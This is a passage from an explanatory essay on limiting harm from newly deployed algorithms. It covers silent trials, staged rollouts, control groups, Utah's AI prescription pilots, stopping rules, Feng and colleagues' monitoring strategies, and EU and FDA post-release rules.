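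No pedestrian can tolerate being killed, so driverless cars don't meet Rodu and Baiocchi's condition of resilience for pedestrians. But human drivers don't meet it either, and refusing driverless cars would leave pedestrians with more human drivers. The condition leaves out how many errors the alternative would make. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have injured pedestrians in about 93 crashes over the distance in which its cars did so in 7. A pedestrian who might be hit by either kind of driver has good reason to prefer the kind that hits fewer people, even if nobody can explain how it drives. Children at bus stops have less reason to rely on Waymo's overall figures, because they don't show how the cars behave around school buses.

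Agnosis is easy for Waymo, which can accept any style of driving that is safe and legal. Most pedestrians probably don't care how a car decides to change lanes either. But many parents believe that a car must wait for a stopped school bus even when the road looks clear, and the law requires it. According to Waymo's recall report, the sensors for detecting pedestrians and avoiding collisions kept working while its cars drove past the buses. That may help explain why nobody was hurt, but it doesn't answer the parents' objection. The district could establish from a single video, without crash statistics, that a car had broken the rule.

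## Limiting harm while the evidence comes in

Disputes like the one between Waymo and Austin's school district are easier to settle before release, when a deployer can still decide how many people a new algorithm will affect and under what conditions to stop using it.

### Silent running and small releases

The safest way to start is to run the algorithm silently. It scores real cases, but staff never see the scores and decide as they did before. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, lists silent trials, pilots and staged rollouts among the steps that often come before a medical AI product's broad release.

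In silent running, an algorithm scores real cases but nobody sees the scores. Because wrong scores then harm nobody, the deployer can measure the algorithm's errors with almost no need to absorb their effects. In four weeks of silent running, a hospital system the size of Michigan Medicine could have estimated, to within about 6 percentage points, the share of cases Epic's model missed.

The outcomes in a silent trial still reflect the old way of deciding. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective would have passed one, because the hospital would have kept sending asthma patients to intensive care. A silent trial also can't show how staff will respond to the scores.

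The next step is to use the algorithm on a small share of cases, which makes resilience easier to achieve. In the earlier example, a lender making 1,000 decisions a week made 510 extra errors before it corrected a fault. Suppose it had used the algorithm for only 50 randomly chosen applicants a week and checked every outcome. It would have taken 24 weeks to correct the fault instead of 17, but at 1.5 extra errors a week, it would have made only 36 extra errors in total.

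If a hospital starts with its simplest cases, it will learn little about how the algorithm performs on difficult ones. A small release is also unlikely to reveal rare errors, which may appear only after the algorithm is in general use.

### A group decided without the algorithm

Once most cases go through the algorithm, the deployer can no longer tell what would have happened without it. The deployer can avoid this by choosing some cases at random and deciding them the old way.

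Treatment halves the 1,000 patients' 40% chance of a heart attack. If the hospital leaves a random 100 of them to doctors who don't see the algorithm's warnings and treat none of them, it should expect about 40 heart attacks in that group and 180 among the other 900, who are treated. The difference in heart attack rates is 20 percentage points, give or take about 10, so the hospital can tell that the programme works.

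The comparison group also makes the algorithm easier to adapt. The algorithm doesn't affect this group's outcomes, so analysts can retrain on them without wrongly concluding that the patients at highest risk are safe.

The objection to the comparison group is that about 20 people in it had heart attacks that the programme would have prevented. Nobody could have known this at the start, when the algorithm might have been useless or harmful. Once the benefit is clear, the hospital has much less excuse for withholding the warnings. A film service could keep a comparison group forever, because the people in it lose very little.

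### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a Utah pilot in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

Human review loosens in three stages, according to a company post quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a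 physician.

Suppose no patient suffers serious harm. By the rule of three, 100 patients are enough to rule out a rate of serious harm above about 3%, and 500 are enough to rule out a rate above about 0.6%. If Nolla then treated 50,000 people, a rate of 0.6% would mean that 300 of them were seriously harmed.

Even those limits may make the AI look slightly safer than it is. In the first stage, physicians can stop a dangerous prescription, so a clean record shows only that the AI and two physicians are safe together. If the 500 patients include the first 100, only 400 will have received prescriptions that no physician had approved, and 400 clean cases rule out only rates above about 0.75%.

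Some harms also take time to appear. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so a patient who joins near the end of a stage may have used the treatment for only a few days when the company counts side effects. The company may never learn of other harms, because a patient with a bad rash might stop using the app.

In the third stage, physicians will miss most of the mistakes that patients don't report. If each faulty prescription has a one in ten chance of review, Nolla will issue ten on average before a physician sees one, however many patients it has. That may be tolerable when the mistake is too weak a cream, but it would be much harder to accept for a drug that could cause internal bleeding.

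### The earlier pilot of renewals

Utah had already allowed an AI to renew prescriptions for drugs of that kind, in a pilot with the company Doctronic that began in January 2026. The AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs, from vitamins to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It excludes controlled substances, and the AI can't change a dose or start a new drug.

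| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions | Issue new acne prescriptions |
| Physicians approve before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| Routine sample after that | 5% to 10% a month | 10% a month |
| Targets for moving on | Measures named, without numbers | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events |

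If no harm is observed, the results would rule out a harm rate above about 1.2% after Doctronic's first phase and 0.24% after its second. But these limits apply to the average rate across very different drugs. If 5% of patients take blood thinners, the first 250 patients will include only 12 or 13 who do, and seeing no harm in 12 patients is compatible with a harm rate of 22%.

The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a stricter rule, under which physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. That would lower the limit for blood thinners to 1.2%. But the agreement itself sets the number at 250 patients in total, which is a weak test for such a varied list of drugs.

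On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing argued that patients were already receiving the normal standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

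That is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it doesn't settle whether the AI should later renew prescriptions without prior approval, because the early record depends on the physicians. A clean record among honest patients is also little evidence of how the system would handle people who lie to get a drug. According to News From The States, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities.

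Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months after the launch. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, according to TechTarget. Physicians therefore disagreed with a recommendation to renew in about 6% of all cases.

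These disagreements are not necessarily the AI's errors, since two physicians may also disagree about the same renewal. It's hard to say whether 91% is good without knowing how often physicians disagree with each other. Nolla's first stage could provide that rate for acne, because two physicians will judge each prescription independently.

Human reviewers can also make mistakes. A physician who has approved 90 sound prescriptions may look less closely at the next one, and the Waymo employee who was asked about a school bus gave the wrong answer. A company could test its reviewers by occasionally giving them prescriptions it knows are wrong and counting how many they catch.

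### Rules for stopping

Doctronic's agreement lists several measures for its first phase, including how often the AI approves a renewal and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no required level for any of them. The state can cancel the pilot if the company misses its safety benchmarks. Without required levels, though, officials could see the 91% first and then decide whether it was enough.

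Setting the rule in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. A rule for how to respond to testers' doubts might have stopped OpenAI from releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

Nolla's rules are clearer, but 100 patients are too few to show reliably whether the AI meets the agreement target. If its true rate of agreement is 90%, it has about a 6% chance of reaching 95% among 100 patients. If its true rate is exactly 95%, it has a 38% chance of falling short. The company could make both mistakes less likely by reviewing more patients before issue, but this would slow the trial.

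The rule against serious adverse events catches common harms but often misses rare ones. An AI that seriously harms one patient in 100 has less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 patients without an event, but one that harms one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance. A safe AI could also fail if a patient fell ill for an unrelated reason, so the rule should specify in advance who decides whether the treatment caused the illness.

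Stopping rules help a deployment adapt because they shorten the time between detecting a fault and responding to it, but they don't shorten the wait for outcomes. Doctronic's agreement calls for a yearly systematic review of clinical outcomes, but the pilot lasts only 12 months unless the state extends it.

### Decisions that people can reverse

A deployer can tolerate more errors if it can undo them. If Michigan's unemployment agency had confirmed that each fraud notice arrived and investigated any reply before collecting money, many of the people it wrongly accused would have had to do some paperwork instead of losing their homes.

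Appeals also help measure errors, as they did for Michigan's auditors, but an agency still needs to investigate a random sample to know its error rate.

In Utah, Doctronic's patients must consent to the AI and can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can also send a prescription renewal to a physician. Patients who object to a black box can therefore avoid it without having to show that it makes mistakes. Defendants and people accused of fraud can rarely opt out of the algorithms used in their cases.

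Short renewals limit how long a mistake can last, but 30 days is long enough for the wrong dose of a blood thinner to do permanent damage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. This gives the company a reason to be careful and patients a claim if its carelessness harms them, although compensation can't undo permanent damage.

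### Six ways to monitor one model

After an algorithm is released, someone has to choose what to monitor. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) show how much depends on that choice in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*. Their example is a model that predicts whether a patient will make an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of going home. A clinician sees the prediction and decides whether to book a follow-up appointment five days after discharge.

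If clinicians trust the model, they book follow-ups mostly for the patients at highest risk. The patients without a follow-up are then unusually healthy, which distorts any estimate of how good the predictions were.

Suppose the model flags 200 patients. Without follow-up, half would have an 80% risk of returning and half a 60% risk, so the model's true precision is 70%. Clinicians book follow-ups for 90 of the 100 higher-risk patients and 50 of the 100 lower-risk patients.

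| Risk without follow-up | Patients | Left without follow-up | Returned | Weight | Weighted returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 30 | 2 | 60 |

Of the 60 patients without follow-up, 38 returned, so the uncorrected precision is 63%. The correction weights each patient by 1/p, where p is the chance that a patient of that kind is left without follow-up. The weighted total is 140 returns among 200 patients, so the corrected precision is 70%.

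The correction fails if clinicians book follow-ups for everyone in the highest-risk group, because no patients without a follow-up are left to represent that group. Feng and colleagues note that this becomes more likely as the model gets more accurate. Even in the example, one extra return in the highest-risk group would add ten to the weighted total.

They compared three standards that a monitor could check, each with a version of the cumulative-sum chart.

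| What the monitor checks | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whether high-risk and low-risk labels are right often enough on average | Easy to explain, and the same measure that justified the model's approval | Can miss a fault that affects one group |
| Whether they are right often enough in each named group | Can find a fault in a named group | Needs more data, and someone must choose the groups |
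| Whether predicted risks are too extreme for any kind of patient | Usually fastest to detect a fault | Harder to interpret, and may react to a very small group |

A hospital can check each standard with its ordinary records or with data from an experiment that assigns follow-ups at random, which makes six monitors. Ordinary records are cheaper, but a monitor that relies on them works only if they include everything that affected both the clinician's choice and the patient's risk. For the first two standards, the hospital must also learn how clinicians use the model before monitoring can begin, and patients are exposed to any faults in the meantime.

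Feng and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of sudden fault, varying the fault's size, which patients it affected and whether it changed the risk with or without follow-up. Among the monitors that corrected for clinicians' choices, those that checked for extreme predictions were consistently best at detecting the fault. A seventh monitor, which made no correction, was the fastest when the fault affected every patient, partly because precision had seemed to fall as soon as the hospital started using the model. It could be among the slowest with other faults.

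Randomising follow-ups sped up detection when the fault affected patients who got a follow-up, because more people got follow-ups in the experiment, but slowed it when the fault affected patients without one. For this model, Feng and colleagues judged it reasonable to check ordinary records for extreme predictions.

That recommendation comes from simulations in which the records contained everything needed, so another hospital shouldn't simply copy it. A hospital should choose one check or run both, depending on what it would do after an alarm. Average precision shows whether the model still meets the standard on which it was approved. A hospital that wants to pause the model before many patients are affected needs the more sensitive check and must accept some alarms that are hard to explain.

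None of the six monitors shows whether using the model keeps patients out of hospital. Finding that out would require a trial of the model itself. Utah's agreement rates measure only how often the AI makes the decision a physician would.

### What the law requires after release

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to monitor the system after release. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. The monitoring must follow a written plan and be proportionate to the risks. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems.

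Article 73 adds deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, generally 15 days after the provider learns of one, or 10 days if someone has died. Article 72 doesn't specify an error rate at which a provider must stop or a kind of monitor to use. One company could track average precision while another looked for faults in each group of patients, and both could comply.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2027 for AI in already regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

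The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relied more on reports of harm. Manufacturers must tell the agency when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of medical AI in use, including how to detect declines, and said the request didn't create new requirements. Several of the researchers who compared the six monitors work at the FDA but don't speak for it.

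Someone has to suspect the device before reporting that it contributed to a death. If an algorithm fails to warn about sepsis, the patient's death may look like an ordinary death from sepsis, and only a comparison of the algorithm's scores with outcomes would reveal the pattern of missed cases.

The FDA has made it easier for manufacturers to update AI devices. Under guidance it completed in December 2024, a manufacturer can ask the agency to authorise a plan for future changes to a device, including how the manufacturer will test them. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time, so it can respond faster to a known fault.

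### When each side holds half the data

A duty to monitor is of limited use if the company that has it can't see the outcomes. The vendor of a hospital algorithm knows when it changed the software and may see the scores, but it is the hospital that knows which patients died. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues expect developers to track drift in a system's performance and adopting organisations to watch for safety problems in daily use, but they warn that separate stores of data may limit monitoring across organisations. The Barcelona employment agency had the same difficulty with its commercial search platform.

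The AI Act only partly solves this. Article 72 allows providers to use data from deployers, and Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant. Neither gives the provider a general right to data on every patient's outcome.

Monitoring each site separately is most dangerous when harms are rare. Suppose 50 hospitals use the same algorithm, its mistakes normally cause one death a year at each, and a fault doubles that rate. By the earlier calculation, a hospital using only its own count would need about nine years to detect the doubling. If all 50 waited that long, the fault would cause about 450 extra deaths. If they pooled their counts, they could detect it in about nine weeks, after about nine extra deaths. This assumes that the fault affects every hospital equally. A fault at a single hospital could go unnoticed in the pooled figures, so each hospital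 should also keep its own count.

Hospitals could do this without handing over patients' records, by each sending the vendor or an independent body the number of patients at each score and how many of them had the outcome. A hospital can make the exchange a condition of buying the software, and a regulator can make it a condition of approval. Utah requires monthly reports from Doctronic, and its agreement with Nolla allows the company to share de-identified data on individual patients with vetted outside auditors.

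Under those terms, some harm could still go unreported. Doctronic must report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who has a stroke after a mistaken renewal may go to a hospital that has never heard of the company. To find such cases, the state would have to match the list of renewals against hospital or insurance records.
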